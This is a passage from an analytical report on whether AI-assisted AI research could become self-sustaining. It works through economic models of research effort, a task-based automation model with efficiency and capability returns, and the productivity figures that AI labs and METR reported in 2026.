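The index also measures general ability, whereas the loop depends only on the abilities that improve algorithms. AI could improve much more at easily checked optimisation problems than at other tasks. Software efficiency could then accelerate while the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy did not.

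### How the 9 percent estimate works

Cunningham and colleagues compare the threshold with the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by 2026 Anthropic staff reported being about four times as productive with AI. Spreading a fourfold gain evenly over 16 points gives

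4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9 percent per point

In log points this is 0.087, below the threshold of 0.154. The product of the three terms is then 0.56, so each doubling of software raises research effort by about 48 percent, less than the 100 percent needed. But if software improved more than about sevenfold a year, r would be high enough for the product to exceed 1.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It comes from self-reports in a staff survey, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls on the company to disclose basic details such as the question's wording. The survey was also about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the 16 points may not match the capability gain behind the answers.

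Even an accurate figure would describe the productivity of people, who are only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues mention this but do not adjust the 9 percent for it. Under Cobb-Douglas, if staff have a weight of one-third, as in Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold. In a separate note on researcher productivity, METR (2026) guesses that a 3.5-fold gain for researchers would double the overall pace of research and development, which implies a weight of 0.55. METR also reports there that Anthropic put the overall gain from Mythos Preview "well short of" twofold. An overall gain below twofold is equivalent to less than 4.5 percent per index point.

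Averaging over the whole period causes an error in the other direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been rising, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the response rose steadily from zero over the 16 points, its latest value is twice the average. The table shows both values in log points.

| Weight of labour in research effort | Average response per index point | Latest response, if it rose steadily from zero |
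|---|---|---|
| 1 (no adjustment) | 0.087 | 0.173 |
| 0.55 | 0.048 | 0.095 |
| One-third | 0.029 | 0.058 |

Without an adjustment for labour's weight, the latest response is above the 0.154 threshold. With either adjustment, it stays below the threshold even if people really are four times as productive. So if r is about 1, the conclusion that progress is not yet self-sustaining holds even with a rising response. But this conclusion depends on experimental compute limiting what more productive researchers can achieve.

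### Estimating the response from inference spending

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate ε_RC without surveys. Suppose the effective number of AI researchers is

N = K C^γ

where γ is the value of better models relative to more inference compute. (It is unrelated to the γ that sets the weight of compute in the CES function.) A laboratory gets its AI researchers by paying for inference, so the elasticity of research effort with respect to N equals the inference share of research spending, S_K. A 1 percent rise in capabilities raises N by γ percent, and therefore

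ε_RC = γ S_K

Cunningham and colleagues derive a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 from two older studies of how developers can trade training compute against inference compute. With γ in this range, a one-point increase in a model's score is equivalent to 16 to 35 percent more inference compute. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the same chips would run the equivalent of 11 to 120 times as many AI researchers. This range is rough because the two studies used different tasks and generations of models.

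The inference share is even less certain, because no laboratory publishes it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the median member of the company's research organisation used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth each used more than $7,000. The average must therefore be at least $940. If usage follows a lognormal distribution, a common shape for quantities this uneven, the average is about $3,800.

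Suppose each researcher costs $4,000 per working day, about $1 million a year, and experiments cost twice as much as staff. Inference then accounts for between 7 and 24 percent of the total cost. OpenAI's costs are presumably below its prices, which would lower the share, but the company also forgoes revenue when it uses chips that could serve paying customers. A plausible range is 5 to 25 percent. The table shows what this implies with r = 1. Its last row assumes that AI has replaced all human researchers and inference accounts for all of labour's one-third share.

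| Inference share of research spending | Response per index point, log points | Product of the three terms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.008–0.015 | 0.05–0.10 |
| 15% | 0.023–0.045 | 0.15–0.29 |
| 25% | 0.038–0.075 | 0.24–0.49 |
| 33% | 0.050–0.100 | 0.33–0.65 |

All of these results are below the threshold. Reaching it would take an inference share of 51 percent if γ is 0.3, and no share would be enough if γ is 0.15. In the last row, progress would accelerate only if r were above 1.5 with γ at 0.3, or above 3 with γ at 0.15.

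The unadjusted 9 percent estimate would require inference to take 29 to 58 percent of research spending, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figures. The 2.9 percent estimate, which gives labour a weight of one-third, requires only 10 to 19 percent. The survey and the spending data are therefore roughly consistent with one index point raising research effort by about 3 percent, a fifth of what the threshold requires. This agreement is modest evidence, since both calculations assume that labs spend half as much on staff as on experiments.

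### How well do the assumptions hold?

#### Cost minimisation

Cost shares equal elasticities only if laboratories spend their money where it adds most to research output. Laboratories can move chips between uses quickly. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August 2026, the computing power used for one kind of training on those models fell by 59 percent within a week, and about 85 percent of what this freed went to other models. Hiring researchers and building data centres takes much longer, so the balance of spending between salaries and chips may stay wrong for years.

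Spending on agents may also lag behind their usefulness. The share of OpenAI's research compute going to internal coding inference rose 100-fold in six months. Either agents suddenly became far more valuable, or the company had been using them too little. If it had been using them too little, its earlier spending understated their elasticity.

#### Constant returns

The assumption of constant returns is harmless unless duplication gets worse as the AI workforce grows, which Trammell expects when coordination cannot keep up.

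The shares are also correct only if the index includes every input. Cunningham and colleagues treat data as an input to capabilities and leave it out of R. If a laboratory spends a quarter of its research budget on data, omitting data makes the share of each other input a third too high.

#### Small changes

Spending on inference may change too quickly for weighting by cost share, which is accurate only for small changes. Suppose inference rises from 0.1 to 10 percent of research spending in six months while inference compute grows 100-fold. Weighting that growth by the initial share adds 0.5 percent to research effort, while weighting it by the final share adds 58 percent. A laboratory with monthly figures could add up the monthly changes and get 11 percent. Annual data are therefore too coarse for an input that grows this fast.

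Forecasters can't observe future budgets, so they must assume how the cost shares will change. If human researchers or experiments become a bottleneck, ε_RC falls as AI improves. Progress can also stall because AI improves only some of the algorithms. If two processes each take half the computation in a training run and AI nearly eliminates the computation one of them needs, overall efficiency only about doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration like this a growth spurt.

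#### Steady growth

Software progress may no longer be steady enough for g_A / g_R to give the right value of r. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks.

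If the pace of software progress doubles within a year and λ and β are both 1, research effort must grow 0.69 log points more than software. If software grows by an average of 1.1 log points over the year, effort grows by 1.8. Dividing software growth by effort growth then gives r = 0.6, although the true value is 1, and would put the threshold at 25 percent instead of 15. Estimates from a period of acceleration therefore make the condition look harder to meet than it is.

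A faster pace does not by itself show that progress has become self-sustaining, because the acceleration may depend on buying more chips. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration at Anthropic to AI assistance. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a laboratory whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. In a model that weights labour at 0.55 and research compute at 0.45, he finds that this extra compute reduces AI's own share of the acceleration to less than half.

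Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, independently derives a similar threshold. He divides the gain in research productivity from a small improvement in AI by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the ratio is above 1, the effects of the improvement grow. A laboratory below this threshold can still progress quickly by adding staff and chips, and a laboratory can cross it before anyone notices an acceleration.

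Burtsev also includes the time it takes for an improvement to reach the next model. With a ratio of 1.5 and six-month development cycles, feedback can magnify a small gain at most 2.25-fold in a year, however much research the laboratory does. In his model, laboratories that learn from one another can exceed the threshold together even if none does alone. For example, if two identical laboratories each have a ratio of 0.6 from their own improvements and gain another 0.5 from the other's, the combined ratio is 1.1. A productivity study inside one company would not measure the 0.5 gained from the other.

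#### AI as another kind of researcher

Combining people and AI in one index assumes that research gets harder for both in the same way. This assumption allows Cunningham and colleagues to take a return estimated mainly from human research and apply it to AI researchers.

The index weights agent and human hours by their cost. OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in August 2026, so an unweighted count of hours would attribute 76 percent of its labour to agents. With the costs assumed above, agents account for between 19 and 49 percent of spending on labour. Cost weights can correct for a difference in the average usefulness of agent and human hours, but not for agents running out of useful ideas sooner than people do.

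Some evidence of this comes from NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent found its first improvements cheaply, then made little progress after spending on the run reached a few thousand dollars. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 percent increase in speed, but their returns diminished much more slowly. The agent's results come from a single run on one narrow problem. If they are typical, a return estimated from human research is too high for AI.

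The experiment also bears on a possible second feedback loop. AI can reduce the compute needed to run models, as well as to train them, so the same chips can support more AI researchers. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues show that the two loops together can produce self-sustaining acceleration even when the main loop is too weak to do so alone. But the second loop matters only if more inference keeps producing useful research, and on NanoGPT it soon stopped doing so.

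Tadepalli considers cheaper AI labour essential. In his model, more capable systems raise the ceiling on research capacity but do not add researchers, so capability gains cannot sustain an acceleration without efficiency gains. The main three-term condition does not separate these effects, because it assumes that more capable models add to research effort even when inference compute is held fixed.

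### What laboratories could publish

Cunningham and colleagues propose a list of data that companies could release. The table gives the items most relevant to the index.

| Quantity | Data requested |
|---|---|
| Growth in software efficiency | Training compute of models released since 2024; efficiency measured at several scales |
| Human labour | Staff by seniority, with researchers and engineers counted separately |
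| Experimental and inference compute | Spending on each, by research area and over time |
| Total research effort | Yearly research spending, with a price index built by the laboratory |
| AI's contribution to research | Share of technical advances produced by AI; results of AI systems working alone on real training problems |

Measuring some quantities, such as ε_RC, requires experiments. A laboratory could randomly assign researchers to models of different capability and compare how much they achieve. The models should be several index points apart. Over a gap of five points, a response of 0.029 log points per index point would raise research effort by 16 percent, while a response at the threshold would more than double it.

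Another experiment would give teams random amounts of staff and experimental compute to measure how easily one can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of this are inconclusive. Randomly reassigning staff and chips is expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead. The result would apply to human staff only if AI labour interacts with compute in the same way.

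The cheapest way to estimate how well researchers and compute substitute for each other is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Under Cobb-Douglas, the gain from doubling both equals the product of the gains from doubling each alone. Managers who expect more than that product are describing complements, and those who expect less are describing substitutes. For example, if doubling either input alone gives a 1.33-fold gain and doubling both gives a twofold gain, the inputs are complements, because the product is only 1.78. With equal weights, these gains correspond to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. The answers would be guesses, but they would bear directly on whether research has a ceiling when compute is fixed.

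Companies have started to release some of this information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI and how the company allocates its computing power. An outside researcher would also need figures for salaries and other research spending to turn the compute allocation into cost shares. Commercial secrecy will probably limit how much more becomes public. When METR assessed Anthropic's acceleration, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

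## Counting research task by task

If research effort is a single number, enough weak researchers can match any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible and gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The basic idea production function implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Counting AI systems in researcher-equivalents also implies that enough copies of a weak model can replace a stronger model or a person.

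*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats research as a large set of tasks, all necessary. AI can do some, and only people can do the rest. Capability, written α, is the share of tasks AI can do. Efficiency is the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. A gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more automated researchers, but it doesn't help with tasks AI cannot do.

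The elasticity of substitution σ measures how far extra output on one task makes up for too little on another. The tasks are complements, so σ is below 1.

### How much research the tasks allow

Suppose a laboratory has L human researchers and an amount X of AI labour, measured in researcher-equivalents on the automated tasks. It divides both among the tasks so as to get as much research as possible. When AI labour is plentiful, people leave the automated tasks and concentrate on the others. The laboratory's research effort, which Tadepalli calls research capacity, is then

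R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This is a CES function whose weights depend on capability. Automating more tasks moves weight from people to AI. The formula holds as long as α is no greater than X/(L+X). Above that, AI labour is spread so thinly that people return to some of the automated tasks, and research capacity is L + X.

The table gives research capacity as a multiple of what the people could do alone. It uses σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, which comes from an Epoch AI model of automation.

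| Share of tasks automated | AI labour 10 times human labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | 370 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 960 | 134,000 |

A laboratory with 1,000 people and the equivalent of a million AI researchers would have only 5,800 people's worth of research capacity if AI could do half of the tasks, and 207,000 if it could do 90 percent. Converting a count of AI researchers into research effort therefore requires knowing which tasks they can do.

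The last column is the human-bottleneck ceiling, the most research that L people can support at a given level of capability:

R_max = L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

With half of the tasks automated, the ceiling of 5.9 is the product of two gains. Twice as many people work on each remaining task, which doubles research. The automated tasks also no longer limit the others, which multiplies research by another 2^(σ/(1−σ)), or 2.96. This ceiling rises as AI learns to do more tasks, unlike the ceiling set by a shortage of chips for experiments.

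The ceiling is very sensitive to σ:

| σ | Ceiling with 50% automated | Ceiling with 90% automated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 |
| 0.61 | 5.9 | 370 |
| 0.83 | 59 | 760,000 |

Tadepalli notes that nobody has estimated σ for human and AI labour across research tasks. He takes his central value from models of the whole economy, which draw on estimates for labour and capital. Some evidence closer to research supports a slightly lower value. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) cites a study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields in which the median estimate was equivalent to σ = 0.5. That study compared research teams made up of different people, so its result may not apply to combinations of people and machines.

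### Automation and weak links in economics

Tadepalli's model takes an approach that economists developed for whole economies and applies it to AI laboratories. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), showed that when tasks are complements, automation has the same effect as making people more productive and machines scarcer, because it concentrates a fixed number of people on fewer tasks and spreads a fixed stock of machines over more.

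They then applied this to research. A single round of automation raises research effort once and usually leaves long-run growth unchanged. But if AI automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the amount of research a constant number of researchers can do grows exponentially. At σ = 0.61, automating a tenth of the remaining tasks each year would let the same staff do 31 percent more research each year, if there were enough machines.

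An economy can easily meet that condition because people keep investing in new machines. A software intelligence explosion has to happen with a fixed stock of chips, so rising efficiency must supply the extra AI labour that investment supplies in Aghion and colleagues' model.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, looked for evidence in US economic history. They call tasks "weak links" because the worst-performed ones limit total output, and they set σ to 0.3. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. But most of the benefit came from using machines for more tasks. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950 while machines improved at their actual pace, the US private business sector would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023.

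This is a historical parallel for the claim that efficiency cannot replace capability, but the data behind it are weak. Jones and Tonetti estimated how many tasks industries automated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, the gap between the yearly improvement of machines and that of people falls from at least 3.6 percentage points to at least 0.1.

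They also calculate the gain from making AI infinitely productive at a fixed set of tasks. If those tasks account for a share s of total cost and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of US output, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1 percent at σ = 0.3. For cognitive tasks that make up a third of output, the gain would be a little under 20 percent. Tadepalli's ceiling is higher because it also includes the gain from moving people to the tasks that AI can't do. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a factor of 2.96 for half of all tasks at σ = 0.61, and moving the people doubles that factor.

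Benjamin Jones makes a similar calculation for a research project with a fixed budget. With σ = 0.5 and machines already accounting for a third of spending, automating 90 percent of the tasks people now do could speed up progress at most 225-fold, and automating 25 percent at most fourfold. A tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over more than half of the human tasks, however good it is at them. These limits assume that every machine becomes infinitely productive, including microscopes and particle accelerators, so they overstate the possible speedup in fields that depend on physical experiments.

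Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that faster economic growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, which delays the largest gains. In a simulation by Jones and Tonetti where the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite only around 2060. That date is a poor guide to AI research because machines in the simulation gain 9.5 percent a year on people, while Tadepalli estimates that AI software efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year.

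### Why an explosion needs both capability and efficiency

To find the condition for an explosion, Tadepalli links both quantities to the level of technology, A:

- efficiency is proportional to A^η, so 1 percent better technology raises AI labour by η percent on the same chips
- the human-only share is 1 − α = A^(−μ), so 1 percent better technology shrinks that share by about μ percent

The human-only share approaches zero but never reaches it. An explosion is still possible, because the ceiling can rise without limit as the share shrinks.

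Suppose efficiency improves quickly and capability slowly. Research capacity cannot exceed the human-bottleneck ceiling, which grows in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)). Substituting the ceiling into the growth-rate equation gives

g_A ≤ θ L^λ A^(λμ/(1−σ) − β)

If the exponent is negative, growth eventually slows even with unlimited AI labour. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who observed that activities where productivity grows slowly take up a rising share of an economy's costs.

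Capability could also improve quickly while efficiency improves slowly. Automating more tasks does not create more AI labour, and research capacity cannot exceed L + X. In the table of research capacities, a laboratory with ten times as much AI labour as human labour has a capacity of 11 with 90 percent of tasks automated, and still 11 with 99 percent. Since X grows as A^η, research capacity can grow no faster than A^η in the long run. If λη is less than β, the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster than the AI workforce grows, and growth slows.

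An explosion therefore requires both of these returns to exceed 1:

efficiency return: r_E = λη / β

capability return: r_C = λμ / ((1−σ)β)

The efficiency return, r_E, is the number of doublings of AI labour that one doubling of cumulative research effort produces. If a doubling of technology doubles the AI workforce, η is 1 and r_E equals the familiar λ/β. The capability return is the number of doublings of the human-bottleneck ceiling that the same doubling of effort produces. The smaller of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates in the long run, so raising the larger one does not help.

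A large but temporary acceleration, which could happen before progress reaches a ceiling, requires much less. With 100 times as much AI labour as human labour, raising the automated share of tasks from 50 to 90 percent makes research capacity 12 times as large, even with no gain in efficiency.

### Turning time horizons into a share of tasks

Efficiency has been measured many times, but there is no list of all AI research tasks from which to calculate α. Tadepalli instead infers α's growth from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. Since 2023, the longest horizon among AI models has doubled about every 131 days, which is a growth rate of 1.93 log points a year.

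A longer horizon automates more research only to the extent that research consists of tasks in the newly covered range. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. He also assumes that, above some length, the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−k), a pattern called a Pareto tail. Each doubling of the horizon then automates the same fraction of the remaining work, 1 − 2^(−k).

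Tadepalli's central estimate of k is 1.31, which means that each doubling automates 60 percent of the remaining work. The estimate comes from the 96 METR test tasks whose length METR measured by timing people. Only 15 of them take longer than four hours, where he starts the tail, and the longest takes 18.5 hours.

| Data | Tasks in the tail | k | Remaining work automated per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
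| METR tasks over 1 hour | 27 | 0.52 | 30% |
| METR tasks over 2 hours | 19 | 0.73 | 40% |
| METR tasks over 4 hours | 15 | 1.31 | 60% |
| Software developers' tasks over 4 hours | 21 | 1.87 | 73% |

The estimate of k more than doubles when the starting point moves from one hour to four hours. If the tail followed the assumed pattern from one hour upwards, the two estimates should be similar. The developers' tasks give an even higher k, but METR had asked them to submit tasks of two hours or less, which removed much of the tail.

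The bigger problem is that research projects can last for months, but the test tasks provide no measured information about work longer than 18.5 hours. METR also chose tasks with clear goals and automatic scoring, so their distribution reflects the design of the test as much as the work of a laboratory. If 2 percent of research tasks always needed people, for example, the capability return would eventually fall to zero, which would rule out an explosion. Research capacity could still rise about 23,000-fold before reaching its ceiling, and data on tasks shorter than a day could not show whether any tasks always need people.

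#### A check against one laboratory's records

Anthropic has measured automation more directly. According to Tadepalli, the company sorted its research on models into 378 task categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. He could not use the ratings because Anthropic published only totals. Chan and colleagues report that the share of this work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026.

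If that share is a fair measure of α, the human-only share fell from 99 to 74 percent in five months, or 0.70 log points a year. Tadepalli's method implies a rate of 2.5. Using the lower rate and keeping his other assumptions would reduce the capability return from 3.45 to about 0.95.

The comparison is rough. It covers only five months, and the company's measure counts work that AI actually did with little supervision, which is a stricter test than being able to do a task half of the time. The share may also be rising faster now than it did on average over those months. Still, the comparison is a reason to doubt that capability is well above the threshold.

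### What the calibration finds

In steady growth, the returns are ratios of growth rates that outsiders can estimate:

r_E = (growth in efficiency) / (growth in research input)

r_C = k × s × (growth in time horizons) / ((1−σ) × growth in research input)

Here s is the share of horizon growth that comes from better software. Tadepalli puts it at 0.46, because software contributed 1.27 log points a year to effective training compute and larger training runs contributed 1.50. The rest of the growth would stop if the stock of chips stopped growing.

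His efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates. He gives half the weight to Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the inference compute needed for a given score on science questions falls by 1.17 log points a year. He splits the other half equally among three estimates of training efficiency: 0.99 for language models, 0.92 for computer vision and 0.09 for language-model improvements that work equally well at any scale. The average is 0.92. Dropping the 0.09 estimate and scaling up the other weights would raise it to 1.08.

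Research input is measured by growth in staff at leading AI companies, which is 0.86 log points a year. The efficiency return is therefore 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07, and the capability return is 3.45. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies AI labour by about 2.1 and the human-bottleneck ceiling by about 11.

Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times.

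| | Central estimate | Median of draws | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

In 49 percent of draws, both returns exceed 1 and an explosion follows. Only the capability return exceeds 1 in 37 percent, only the efficiency return in 7 percent, and neither in the remaining 7 percent. Tadepalli stresses that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence and the data are too poor for a precise probability.

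The median capability return is well below the central estimate because the ranges for k and σ extend much further down than up. Neither input brings the return below 1 when the others stay at their central values. The return is 1.4 with k at 0.52 and 1.9 with σ at 0.3, but 0.76 with both changes.

Efficiency is the smaller return in 80 percent of draws, which Tadepalli considers a firmer result than the share of explosions. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, and learning the other five inputs exactly would remove only 24 percent. No explosions occur in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85 percent of draws in the fastest fifth. This makes a good case for measuring efficiency in the newest AI models, though the ranking of uncertainties covers only the inputs in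 Tadepalli's model.

#### Staff growth as the only input

Both returns are divided by growth in research input, so the choice of what to count affects them equally. Tadepalli's central estimate counts only staff. The table shows two alternatives he mentions, with the other inputs at their central values.

| Research input | Growth per year, log points | Efficiency return | Capability return |
|---|---|---|---|
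| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 0.21 | 4.4 | 14 |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 0.86 | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| Staff and experimental compute | 1.15 | 0.80 | 2.6 |

Counting experimental compute lowers the efficiency return below 1. Tadepalli uses 1.15 as the upper end of his range. He prefers staff growth for the central estimate because the compute in his model runs AI researchers, not experiments. This keeps the model consistent, but the historical efficiency gains in the numerator came from laboratories that bought more chips for experiments every year.

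The periods used for the efficiency return do not match either. Staff growth is measured since late 2022, when companies were expanding unusually fast, while three of the four efficiency estimates cover roughly the decade from 2012. If research staff grew more slowly in that decade, dividing the older efficiency gains by recent staff growth makes the efficiency return too low. The capability return avoids this problem because Tadepalli uses the growth of time horizons since 2023.

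The model leaves out experimental compute, which matters again in the forecast because its supply stops growing. In Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, labour has a weight of one-third in research effort. If that weight is right, inputs combine as in a Cobb-Douglas function, and better software does not reduce the compute that experiments need, then both returns in the last row must be divided by three. This lowers the efficiency return to 0.27 and the capability return to 0.86, so neither condition holds. The 49 percent therefore applies to a laboratory where experiments never become scarce.

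#### Quality within a task, and full automation

Splitting research into tasks only partly answers the objection about Radford. The model treats better AI performance on an automated task as greater efficiency, so a large amount of mediocre work on that task can still replace a little excellent work. If choosing research directions is one of the tasks, enough poor choices can replace a good one. Tadepalli accepts this and argues that it is easier to believe about a single task than about research as a whole. But this assumption means the model cannot represent an explosion driven by AI systems whose research judgement is far better than any person's.

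The model also excludes full automation, which some forecasters expect within a few years. If AI could do every task, human bottlenecks would no longer cap research capacity, which would equal L + X. The efficiency condition would then be the only one left, and it holds in 56 percent of Tadepalli's draws.

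## Productivity gains reported by AI laboratories

Forecasts of AI-driven acceleration need an estimate of how much AI adds to research today. In 2026, AI companies and METR published several figures, ranging from no significant speed-up at one company to a 100-fold rise at another. The figures conflict less than they seem to, because some measure input, such as the computing power that coding agents use, and others measure output, the pace at which AI models improve. Measures of activity, such as how much code engineers write, and surveys of how much more people think they get done fall in between.

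### What staff report

In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive (Cunningham and colleagues). A month earlier, Anthropic had reported a gain of about fourfold among its own staff in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. By November, Anthropic staff were informally reporting a 12-fold gain from the company's internal models, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

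Self-reports like these are hard to trust. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and question framing, and cited its own earlier research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated. In a 2025 METR trial, AI made experienced open-source developers less productive.

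Even an accurate answer to a question about productivity gains depends on how the question is interpreted. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on analysis. With AI, the same analysis takes 20 hours, and the researcher spends the other 20 on charts and small tools that would have taken 120 hours by hand. The whole week's work would have taken 160 hours without AI, so the gain is fourfold. For the original analysis alone, the gain is twofold. If the charts and tools are worth only as much to the research as ten more hours of analysis by hand, output has risen from 40 hours' worth to 50, a gain of 25 percent.

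Only the 25 percent should count as research effort. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog makes the same objection to asking how much AI speeds up current work, or what fraction of that work it does, because AI changes which work a company chooses to do.

### Code and computing power

Counting code avoids relying on anyone's judgement. Cunningham and colleagues report that Favaro and Clark of Anthropic found a roughly eightfold rise in the lines of code merged (accepted into the company's shared codebase) per engineer per day between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But more code may not produce proportionally more research results, because AI systems may write longer programs than people would, and engineers may ask for programs that nobody would have written by hand.

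Favaro and Clark also compared the research decisions of AI models and human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. This win rate measures the quality of the work rather than its volume, but no formula converts it into a research speed-up.

The share of OpenAI's research compute going to internal coding inference, which is a research input, rose 100-fold in six months. This increased research effort by far less than 100-fold, because coding agents started from a very small share of research spending.

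Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Simple arithmetic can reconcile this report with the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### From faster coding to faster research

If coding takes a share c of research time and AI makes it k times as fast, the whole job takes (1 − c) + c/k as long as before. Research therefore speeds up by a factor of

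1 / ((1 − c) + c/k)

If coding is 20 percent of the work, even infinitely fast coding leaves the other 80 percent, so research speeds up by at most 25 percent. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

| Coding's share of the work | Coding twice as fast | 8 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.78 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 |

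Suppose AI writes 80 percent of a company's code and coding used to take 20 percent of its researchers' time. AI then saves at most 16 percent of their time, a speed-up of 1.19. If they spend half of the saved time checking the AI's code, the speed-up falls to 1.09. A company could easily miss a gain that small in its record of progress.

The formula assumes that each unit of research needs a fixed amount of code, but Favaro and Clark's figure suggests that this amount has grown. If coding took half of an engineer's time and the code per unit of research had stayed the same, code per engineer could at most have doubled. An eightfold rise means that each unit of research now comes with at least four times as much code.

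Some of the extra code may be useless, but some may replace other work. A researcher who can test ten ideas quickly spends less time deciding which one to test. To allow for this substitution, we can treat code and other work as Cobb-Douglas inputs, with weights equal to their original shares of working time. Eight times as much code then multiplies researchers' output by 1.5 if coding originally took 20 percent of their time, and by 2.8 if it took 50 percent.

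In the task model, automating 20 percent of tasks gives the same 25 percent limit if σ is zero. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the limit is 77 percent.

These gains are in labour alone. If labour has a weight of 0.55, as METR's guess implies, the 2.8-fold gain becomes a 1.8-fold gain for research as a whole, and the 1.5-fold gain becomes 1.26-fold.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

Measuring output avoids having to value each task. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR did this at Anthropic in autumn 2026 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Over 11 weeks, the team examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI usage, and interviewed about 15 employees.

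The main published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing on other evidence as well, METR judges that progress is about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

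The estimated acceleration depends on which models are included. It fell to 1.4-fold when METR included other developers' models. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, he thinks one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate had not changed.

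In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a speed-up above two plausible.

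Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking most of the strongest evidence, and METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Lorica points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so messier work may have sped up less.

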